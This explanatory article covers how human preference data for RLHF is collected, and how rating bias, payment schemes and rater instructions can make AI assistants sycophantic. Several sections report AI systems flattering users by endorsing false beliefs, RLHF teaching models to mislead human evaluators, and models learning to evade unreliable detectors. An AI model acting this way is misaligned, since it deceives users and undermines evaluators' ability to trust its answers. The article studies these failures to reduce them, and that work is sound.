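# Collecting Human Feedback That Resists Sycophancy and Rewards Truthfulness

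## From human comparisons to a trained model

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In one of these stages, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. These people are called raters, whether a company hires them or they are ordinary users clicking a button, and their choices are called preference data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly.

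The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, adds a practical reason: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a rater may like an answer for reasons other than its being right, and an answer that agrees with its reader is pleasant to read. If raters tend to prefer such answers, training can teach the assistant to tell people what they already believe. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to roll back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

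### One comparison, start to finish

Suppose a user mistakenly writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space and asks what else astronauts can see. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A accepts the claim and names a few more monuments. Answer B corrects it, then mentions city lights at night. A rater sees the two side by side and picks one. The rater may know the fact, look it up, or choose whichever answer reads better.

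The pick then goes to a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, r. To connect numbers with picks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick answer A, which agrees with the user, over answer B. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B fit this almost exactly, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Scores of 6 and 5 fit equally well, because the formula uses only the difference. The reward model's scores are inaccurate at first, and training on each pick raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. Over many thousands of picks, the model learns what chosen answers have in common. If agreement with the user is one of those things, the model will also score agreeing answers higher on prompts that no rater saw.

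Next, the assistant writes several answers to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an algorithm called GRPO for this step in an experiment on sycophancy. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two answers, the results are equal and opposite, and their size is the same whether the scores differed by 1 or 0.1. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore change the assistant about as much as a strong one. Developers also repeat the whole cycle, because comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, according to Lambert.

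The score leaves out much of the rater's judgment. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that a single number combines honesty, tone, length and helpfulness with the effects of the rater's culture and the screen layout. The formula also assumes a consistent scale. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. Training also tends to discard the strength of a preference. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, but training then reduced each mark to a win or loss. A win is also only relative, since both answers may be wrong and the winner just less wrong.

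The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model or an answer wins, regardless of who judged or what the prompt was. Answer A's win rate of 73 percent does not show whether the 73 raters who chose it believed the myth themselves, had no time to check, or knew better and liked the friendlier tone. A record of provenance could settle this by showing who gave each judgment, under which instructions, on what kind of prompt, and with what checking. Public datasets keep some of this information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a cleaned version of HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from NVIDIA, that contains the prompt, both answers, the verdict, and a sentence or two in which a human explains the verdict. The explanation gives the rater's reason for the choice, but not what the rater knew or looked up. Before the cleaning,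 about 35 percent of the rows, excluding ties and multilingual prompts, were exact duplicates, which a simple count would have treated as separate votes.

### When agreement is the right answer

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating the user when the case calls for correction, qualification or disagreement. Warranted agreement is agreement with a claim that is valid, or with a preference that is the user's own to have, and it is not sycophancy. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge the user's claim before judging the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims under seven labels, and four of their examples show why a simple count of agreements goes wrong:

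- "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid. An assistant that agrees is doing its job.
- "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is false, and agreement is sycophantic.
- "Remote work is more productive" is contested, with evidence on both sides. A good answer lays out the disagreement, and a flat yes claims more than anyone knows.
- "My boss yelled at me today" is a personal experience. The assistant cannot check it and normally has no reason to dispute it, so acknowledging it is fine. Endorsing a plan of revenge would be another matter.

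If 70 of 100 users state something valid and 30 state something false, an assistant that agrees with the 70 and corrects the 30 has made no mistakes, yet counting agreements gives it a sycophancy rate of 70 percent. An assistant that contradicts everyone scores zero, so training against this measure would teach a model to be contrary. Counting all agreement as sycophancy can also put too much blame on raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the valid cases from the false ones, they found that raters' lean towards validating answers was modest and often largest where agreement was appropriate.

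Truthfulness is a separate property. It concerns whether an answer's claims are correct and whether its stated confidence fits the evidence. An assistant that repeats the Great Wall myth in reply to a neutral question is untruthful but not sycophantic, because the user expressed no belief to flatter. An answer can also be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, if it leaves out the one objection the user needed to hear. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, try to catch such cases by requiring three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply moves towards it; and that movement reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth alone does not count, and neither does changing one's mind on new evidence. They have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is more a careful proposal than a proven instrument. Labelling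 claims works where a claim can be checked against a reference, but it helps little with advice or taste, where flattery may do as much harm.

"Diversity" can also mean two things. One is a range of people and values among the raters, which is the aim of Community Alignment, a preference dataset with raters in five countries. The other is the range of answers that the trained model can still give. Having more diverse raters does not guarantee a wider range of answers. If 60 percent of a very mixed group of raters prefer a blunt style and 40 percent prefer a gentle one, a single reward model scores the blunt style higher, and an assistant trained heavily on that score will be blunt with everyone.

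### The choices behind each judgment

A collection protocol is the full set of choices behind a judgment. The table lists the main choices and one way each could lead raters to favour agreement. These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them varies widely.

| Choice | How it could favour agreement |
|---|---|
| Prompts | If most users in the sample state valid claims, agreeing answers win for good reasons, and the model may learn to agree in general. |
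| Answers shown | If both answers accept a false belief, the rater has no correction to reward. |
| Rater | A person who wrote the prompt may be judging a challenge to their own opinion. A rater without subject knowledge may share the user's mistake. |
| Question asked | "Which do you prefer?" invites approval. "Which is more accurate?" points the rater at the facts. |
| Scale | Without a "tie" option, a rater who sees no difference in substance may let the pleasanter tone decide. |
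| Timing | A judgment given at once comes before the user has acted on the answer and found out whether it was right. |
| Time allowed | A short limit leaves room to read an answer but not to check it. |
| Tools | Without search or sources, raters fall back on what sounds right. |
| Pay | A flat fee per task rewards speed. Bonuses for matching other raters can reward the popular view. |
| Record | If only the winner survives, nobody can later find the picks that agreement decided and give them less weight. |

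It is hard to decide whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, a question Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring. Separating the roles is meant to avoid sycophancy, but it may be awkward in a long conversation, because someone has to pick an answer before the next message can follow, and an outside rater cannot easily step in each time. Existing datasets handle this differently. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, users vote on replies to their own prompts. For HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, paid workers were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, which encourages them to take the user's side.

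Time and pay depend more on what a client will tolerate than on design. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory says the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and tasks that ran over then went unpaid. This is one worker's account, but anyone paid on those terms has a reason to skip the fact-check. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, has caught people using AI to rate AI answers, according to a spokeswoman's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, relayed in Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. A dataset may list these AI-generated ratings as human judgments.

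### What the laboratories disclose, and how much AI now judges

Outsiders know very little about how the leading laboratories make these choices. A laboratory and its data vendor agree on detailed written instructions, which the public usually doesn't see. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. It later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose makers have published all of its human preference data and how they collected it.

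*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, including what instructions they give the people who produce their data. On the group of questions about acquiring data, which includes the one about instructions, Google scored 33 percent, Anthropic 25, OpenAI 8 and xAI 0. IBM scored 100 percent, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to, though IBM is not competing at the frontier in the way the others are.

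More recent documents have not filled the gap. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, has two sentences on data that the company and its vendors create, and does not describe raters or their instructions. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes its crowd workers in less than a page.

Because of the same secrecy, the balance between human and AI judgments is unknown for the newest commercial models, as Lambert notes, though professional workforces still produce data for the most popular ones. In published research, the move from human raters to AI judges is well under way. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this move as a basic dividing line between methods and describes systems in which a model grades its own answers during training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*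 (2026), a typical case, a large language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, with no human ratings.

AI judges are cheap and do not tire, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that their preferences differ substantially from people's and sometimes follow surface features such as length. It suggests letting the judges open the documents that an answer cites. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also cautions against treating AI judges as a straightforward replacement for people.

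Some of the human work has shifted from picking answers to writing the criteria a machine will use to pick them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on this labour market, follows a former journalist who spent hours on each task writing a question, an ideal answer and a long list of what made it ideal. Such a list is called a rubric, and it can favour sycophancy just as human comparisons can. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model draft a rubric for "supportiveness", without any mention of sycophancy, the rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and marked down those that challenge them.

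## Theory: how rating bias spreads through training, and what payment can do about it

If raters slightly favour responses that agree with the user, the trained assistant can favour them much more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens and which comparisons matter. A payment scheme helps against sycophancy only if it changes what raters choose in those comparisons.

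### How training amplifies a lean

Take a prompt that signals a false belief. Each possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it, and the model's sycophancy is the share of its answers that agree. RLHF pushes the model towards answers with high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The best compromise between the two has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

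Here r is the reward model's score and β is the optimisation strength, which grows as the developer loosens the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer gets a multiplier, exp(β × r), and a larger β widens the differences between the multipliers.

The first theorem follows from this formula:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and it is positive when agreeing answers tend to have the larger multipliers. Optimisation therefore raises agreement on a prompt exactly when agreement and the exponentiated score already go together before training begins. Because each answer either agrees or corrects, the same change can also be written as:

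change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers of the agreeing and correcting answers. If the model almost always corrects the user's belief at the start of training, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and training has few agreeing answers to amplify. A model that consistently states a fact, whatever the user thinks, is therefore partly protected from biased ratings about it.

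### The comparisons that create the gap

On such a prompt, a rater may compare two answers that agree with the user's false belief, two that correct it, or one of each. Only the last kind, a mixed pair, can teach the reward model to score agreement above correction. A choice between two agreeing answers may teach it about clarity or tone, but not about whether the user needed correcting. Mixed pairs can also be scarce. If 30 percent of a model's answers agree with the false belief, two answers drawn at random form a mixed pair 42 percent of the time. If 5 percent agree, the figure is under 10 percent.

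Shapira and colleagues measure how strongly raters favour agreeing answers with a mixed-pair bias statistic. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that raters choose the agreeing answer into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so 50 percent becomes 0, 55 percent about 0.20, and 45 percent about −0.20. They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighting each pair by how often the starting model would produce it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough of them, this statistic equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. When it is positive, weak optimisation raises agreement.

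The statistic measures a lean towards whatever the user believes, and it can be positive for users on both sides of the same dispute. Balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing prompts therefore does not remove the lean, because the reward model can still learn to score responses higher when they agree with the user.

As a simplified example, suppose 30 percent of a model's initial answers agree with a false belief, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 percent of mixed pairs. Assume also that all agreeing answers share one score, all corrections share another, and β is 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.20 higher, so their multiplier is exp(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, against 1 for corrections. The odds of agreement rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30 to about 54 percent.

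Small differences between raters change the outcome substantially. If raters chose agreement 52 percent of the time instead of 55, the share would end at about 39 percent, and if they chose it 45 percent of the time, it would fall to about 14 percent. A model that began with 1 percent agreement would stay below 3 percent even with raters who chose agreement 55 percent of the time. The value of 5 is arbitrary, since β depends on the scale of the scores. With a value of 1 the share would reach 34 percent, and with 10 it would reach 76 percent.

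### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The share of mixed pairs in which agreement wins is simpler than the average log-odds, but it can give the opposite result because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and plausible, and each beats a correction 60 percent of the time. The tenth is absurd and wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of mixed pairs overall, yet the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower on average, even though agreement got most of the raters' votes. The reverse can also happen if corrections win most comparisons but a few disastrous ones lose so badly that agreement gets the higher average score.

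Even the average score can be a poor guide when optimisation is strong. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at a strength of 0.5 its share rises from 30 to about 34 percent. At a strength of 2, the rare excellent corrections have such large multipliers that agreement falls to about 7 percent. Developers who check only average scores would miss this effect, and they would also miss the reverse case, where a few unusually charming sycophantic answers make agreement more common despite its lower average.

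The mixed-pair statistic can give the wrong direction when raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for example because raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is about 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower than correction. They prove that the statistic still gives the right direction if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. Anyone using it as a warning sign would have to estimate that error too.

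### What happened with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user asks a question such as "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" and hesitantly guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

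The reward models favoured correction on the remaining 60 to 70 percent of prompts, so they had not learned a general rule that agreement is good, and the danger comes from particular prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted behaviour using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Because only the ranking counts, a small difference in score can have a large effect. If 30 percent of answers agree and all of them score even slightly above every correction, picking the best of 4 gives an agreeing answer 76 percent of the time, and picking the best of 16 does so almost always. Shapira and colleagues also compared an openly available model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, though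 that comparison is less controlled.

These tests have limits. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and practical algorithms such as GRPO follow the formula only loosely. The model was told to support the user's view in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the two sets may also differ in warmth or confidence. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. Most importantly, no new raters took part, so the experiments support only the step from scores to behaviour, and the step from raters' choices to scores rests on the mathematics.

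Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction to apply after feedback is collected. The developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, choosing the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. In the simplified example, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 30 percent, but does not lower it. The method requires software that can recognise false beliefs and answers that agree with them, including through hints and omissions, and training against an unreliable detector may teach the model to evade it. The researchers have not tested the minimal penalty in practice, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy.

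### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

The mathematics does not explain why raters would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same belief and pick the answer that matches it. They call this second reason self-agreement. If it matters a great deal, raters should favour agreement most under author-coupled rating, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent rating.

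An experiment could settle this conjecture about people. Researchers would ask people to write prompts about checkable facts and record what each writer believes. For every prompt that contains a mistake, they would prepare one answer that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it, similar in length and tone. They would then randomly assign each pair to be rated by the prompt's writer or by someone else, and compare the mixed-pair statistics of the two groups. They would also need to train a reward model and an assistant on each set of ratings, since the conjecture covers both.

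The independent raters should also state their own beliefs before they see the answers. If raters who share the mistake favour agreement as strongly as the authors do, then authorship adds nothing to the bias, and independent rating helps only because a second person is less likely to hold the mistaken belief. In that case, neither group would catch a common myth. If the authors favour agreement more strongly than other believers do, then something about having one's own words corrected matters too.

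The experiment would need about 4,300 comparisons in each group to distinguish a 55 percent rate of agreement from a 52 percent rate, by the usual standards of statistical testing and assuming independent judgments. A difference that small would be worth finding because, in the simplified example, it separates an assistant that agrees 54 percent of the time from one that agrees 39 percent.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found different agreement gaps in three datasets that gave raters different roles, but those datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of authorship. For now, independent rating is a sensible precaution because the proposed mechanism is plausible.

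### Paying for honest confidence

Payment could reduce rating bias if it gave raters a reason to check a claim before choosing. The cleanest tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. It requires a question with a right answer, such as "Is this answer correct?", because a preference can't be proven wrong.

One such rule pays $10 × (1 − (1 − q)²), where q is the confidence that the rater placed on whatever turned out to be true. Suppose a rater is 70 percent sure that an answer is correct:

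- Reporting 70 percent pays $9.10 if the answer is correct and $5.10 if it is not, or $7.90 on average.
- Reporting 100 percent pays $10 or nothing, or $7.00 on average.
- Reporting 50 percent pays $7.50 either way.

Honest reporting earns the highest expected payment at every level of confidence. Simpler formulas often lack this property. Under a rule that pays $10 × q, the rater in the example would expect $5.80 for reporting 70 percent and $7.00 for claiming certainty.

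A proper scoring rule also gives raters a financial reason to check answers. A rater who has no idea expects $7.50, and one who looks up the answer gets $10, so checking is worth $2.50. A rater who is already 90 percent sure expects $9.10, so checking is worth only 90 cents. This makes the rule weaker against sycophancy, because a rater who firmly shares the user's misconception has the least reason to check it.

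*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reasonable-looking bonus can depart from this ideal. The experiment found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. Students judged whether computer programs were correct and stated their confidence. The table lists the payments and the average payment a rater would expect when 50 or 75 percent sure of the verdict.

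| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay when 50% sure | Expected pay when 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

If p is the rater's real confidence in the verdict, claiming certainty pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and claiming 75 percent pays 2 + 2p. The first is larger whenever p is above 1/6, so anyone who is at least 50 percent sure has the highest expected pay when claiming full confidence, even if the verdict was a guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

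Their choice had a practical reason. A quadratic rule with the same range, from $1 to $9, would pay $7 for answering "unsure", and a student could collect that without reading the program. The rule would give students a reason to report their confidence honestly, but it would leave only $2 to reward the work of becoming certain. Researchers who want both effort and calibrated confidence have to pay for a wider range or accept some distortion. In preference data, that distortion means a lucky guess and a careful verification can both be recorded as "100 percent" confident.

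### Gold items

Scoring rules need a known answer, and most preference data has none, so companies usually hide some gold items, comparisons whose right answer they already know, among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied a scheme that pays raters a base wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on these items. Their analysis found that the right answer to a gold item should be highly certain, and that the item should look like all the others so that raters cannot save their effort for the gold items. On Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, such items were better than standard attention checks at revealing how raters were working.

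Ordinary gold items, which pair a coherent answer with nonsense, catch only careless raters. A rater with a strong taste for flattery will still pass. To address sycophancy, gold items have to be mixed pairs about beliefs verified to be false. They also need counterparts where the user is right, because otherwise raters could pass by always choosing the answer that disagrees. With equal numbers of both, a rater who always picks agreement or always picks disagreement gets half of them right.

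Liu, Cai and colleagues use reward models to help choose gold items, which is cheap and works for spotting clear differences in quality. But on about a third of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, public reward models gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. If a company builds a gold set from such scores without separately checking the facts, it could pay raters for choosing sycophantic answers.

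Cost is the other obstacle. Suppose a fact-check takes two minutes, the rater values time at $20 an hour, and checking raises the chance of a right choice from 60 to 95 percent. Each check then costs the rater 67 cents. If one item in twenty is gold and raters cannot tell which, the bonus for each correct gold item must be about $38 to make checking every item worthwhile. If one in five is gold, the bonus must be about $9.50. Either way, the company pays bonuses that average around $1.80 per comparison. These figures are invented, but they show why a token bonus is unlikely to buy real verification. A company could spend less by giving raters the relevant sources, which would shorten each check.

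### Paying for effort when there is no right answer

A company that buys preference data cannot see how hard a rater works. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here, the company) pays, the agent (the rater) chooses how hard to work, and the contract can depend only on what the principal observes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to preference raters. In its model, a rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The company wants a high η and has to infer it from the rater's choices.

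The obvious way to check raters is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, but this works poorly when people reasonably disagree. Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer the first answer in every pair. A perfectly diligent rater then matches an equally diligent expert only 58 percent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items matches 56.4 percent of the time, so telling them apart takes many checks. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a reliable verdict needed between 100 and 500 checked items per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. For a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo 10 to 50 percent of a week's work, which could remove the reason for hiring the rater.

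They propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. If careful raters almost never change their minds, the diligent rater matches their own earlier choice about 99 percent of the time, and the rater who occasionally flips a coin does so about 89 percent of the time. This difference is far easier to see, and nobody has to decide who was right. The method works best when raters don't remember their first choice, because a rater who remembers it can repeat it without thinking.

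The company can pay raters a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or pay them an amount that rises steadily with their share of matching choices. Both contracts fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw effort directly, because luck affects the pay and raters who dislike risk want compensation for that. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under rising pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under rising pay and to a little under half under a threshold bonus. They also show that no other contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than rising pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues find the same 1/√(n log n) rate for threshold bonuses based on gold items.

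The model assumes that raters who make little effort choose at random. Random choices add noise and pull the log-odds on mixed pairs towards zero, but they do not favour agreement. A rater who saves time by always choosing the agreeing answer biases the data towards agreement, yet matches every repeated item and earns more than a careful colleague who sometimes reconsiders. Repeated items are a sound test of attention, but a company that relied on them alone could end up paying raters more for sycophantic choices.

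### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Peer prediction tries to work without known answers by paying raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it as a way to obtain truthful judgments when nobody can observe the truth in time. It pays only for informative agreement, meaning agreement beyond what the raters' general habits would produce, because raters paid simply to match could all choose the left-hand answer every time.

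In one simple version, two raters judge the same pair of answers, and each earns a dollar if their choices match. The company then compares one rater's choice on a second, unrelated pair with the other rater's choice on a third, and deducts a dollar from each if those match. Raters who always choose the left-hand answer match both times and earn nothing. Suppose instead that each rater independently finds the better answer 80 percent of the time, and that it appears equally often on the left and right. They match 68 percent of the time on the same pair and 50 percent of the time on unrelated pairs, so each earns 18 cents on average, which they can only do by reading the answers.

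This safeguard fails when raters share a taste for agreement. Suppose every pair contains one agreeing and one correcting answer in random positions, and the user is wrong in 40 percent of cases. If all raters pick the agreeing answer, they always match on the same pair and match half the time on unrelated ones, which earns them 50 cents each. If one rater starts checking the facts, that rater matches the others only in the 60 percent of cases where the user is right, and earns 10 cents. The payment rewards whatever pattern the raters share, so if everybody checked, they would each earn 50 cents again, but for more work than picking the agreeing answer.

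A company could partly fix this by recording each choice as "agreeing" or "correcting" instead of "left" or "right". Always choosing agreement would then count as a habit and earn nothing, while a group of fact-checkers would earn about 48 cents each. A lone fact-checker among flatterers would still earn nothing, the same as the flatterers. The fix requires someone to classify the answers beforehand, and it does not help with a misconception that most raters sincerely hold. Those raters would endorse the popular myths and correct the obscure ones, so their choices would match because they share beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Shared errors can also have causes other than beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the raters' own state as a separate source of bias, with its own pattern of correlation.

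Bayesian truth serum, an older method that the survey also covers, may do better in some of these cases. Raters give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If raters expect 20 percent of the group to choose the correction and 30 percent do, choosing the correction earns a bonus. People who know both the fact and the popular mistake could therefore earn the bonus even when they are in the minority. It is unclear whether paid raters would predict one another well enough on mixed pairs.

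The formal guarantees behind peer prediction are also limited. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses the method to evaluate and train language models, restates the classical result that when all participants start from the same prior beliefs, honest reporting earns them the most. It calls that assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can take its place. In either case the guarantee covers honesty but not accuracy, so participants may still honestly report a common misconception.

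Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, identify a problem with how scores are turned into pay. The standard guarantees concern a rater's average score and assume that the value of the pay rises linearly with the score. A rater who gets a bonus only above some threshold cares about the chance of reaching it, and a dishonest strategy with a lower average score might offer a better chance. They propose a stronger condition, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty does, and a mechanism that meets it when raters choose between two options. This makes peer payments safer to combine with ordinary bonuses, but it doesn't reduce the bias that raters share.

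### Raters with a stake in the result

So far the raters have cared only about money and effort. Some may want to influence the model, for example because they hold strong political views or work for a company whose products it discusses. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 mechanism by Hao and Duan for raters who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result their way. In it, the company learns over repeated rounds whose reports are the most accurate.

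Another approach changes how the company combines the ratings. Suppose five raters score how much better a correction is on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 4. The last rater can raise the average to 4.8 by answering 10, but the median stays at 4 however much that rater exaggerates. The median also ignores how strongly raters feel when they are sincere, for example if two of them really think the correction deserves a 10. The economics survey likewise reports that better protection against manipulation can make the final model worse in strategyproof RLHF, which removes the incentive to misreport.

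Sycophantic ratings usually don't require raters to misreport their preferences strategically. A rater who sincerely likes to see users reassured will report that preference truthfully under any of these rules, and a strategyproof method will leave it unchanged. Of the payments considered here, only those tied to a verified fact give such a rater a reason to choose the response that corrects the user, and they work only for claims that somebody has verified.

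## Written instructions: what raters are asked to reward

A rater who prefers reassuring responses may still choose one that corrects the user if the instructions say that accuracy comes first. Instructions are easy to change, and they can cover advice and other matters where raters can't be paid for matching a verified answer because none exists. But a published guideline shows only what a company asked raters to do, and they may have read it loosely or forgotten it after many items.

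### From intuition to written rules

The earliest guidelines left much to the raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the loose criteria. They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that only helpful and honest answers deserved a reward, which they think made the models somewhat more honest. But they did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, even though clicking a link is about the easiest check a rater can make. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected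 by chance.

OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT were far more detailed, but the priorities changed between training and testing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the data used to train the reward model. In the final evaluations of the finished assistant, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

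Under the evaluation guidelines, a less truthful answer can still win if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If "slightly" is read leniently, an answer that accepts the Great Wall myth and adds a detailed list of sights might qualify. For borderline cases, the guidelines instruct raters to pick the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which puts them in the user's place, much as HH-RLHF did.

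*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no statement of how OpenAI ranks these goals for GPT-4 or its later models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both reject flattery, but neither is a list of questions for raters.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The researchers wrote 23 short rules for it, such as a ban on threatening statements, and gave raters one rule at a time. The rater tried to make Sparrow break that rule and then judged whether it had. Some rules covered errors that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

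### Opinion or verdict: what newer datasets ask

NVIDIA switched from scores to comparisons in its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States gave each answer separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using written criteria for every level of each scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters compared each pair of answers and said which was better, by how much and why.

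The instructions for Community Alignment, printed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), tell raters to rely solely on their own opinion and to avoid the influence of news articles "or other sources of information". This is sensible for a question about how to console a grieving friend, but it gives a rater who believes the Great Wall is visible from space no reason to check. The risk is lower for the prompts the researchers supplied, because they told the model that drafted those prompts to avoid misinformation, politics and physical health. But raters also wrote their own prompts, and the suggested topics included religion and politics. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker lean towards agreement in this dataset than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, so the instructions alone are not enough to predict how strongly raters will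 favour agreement.

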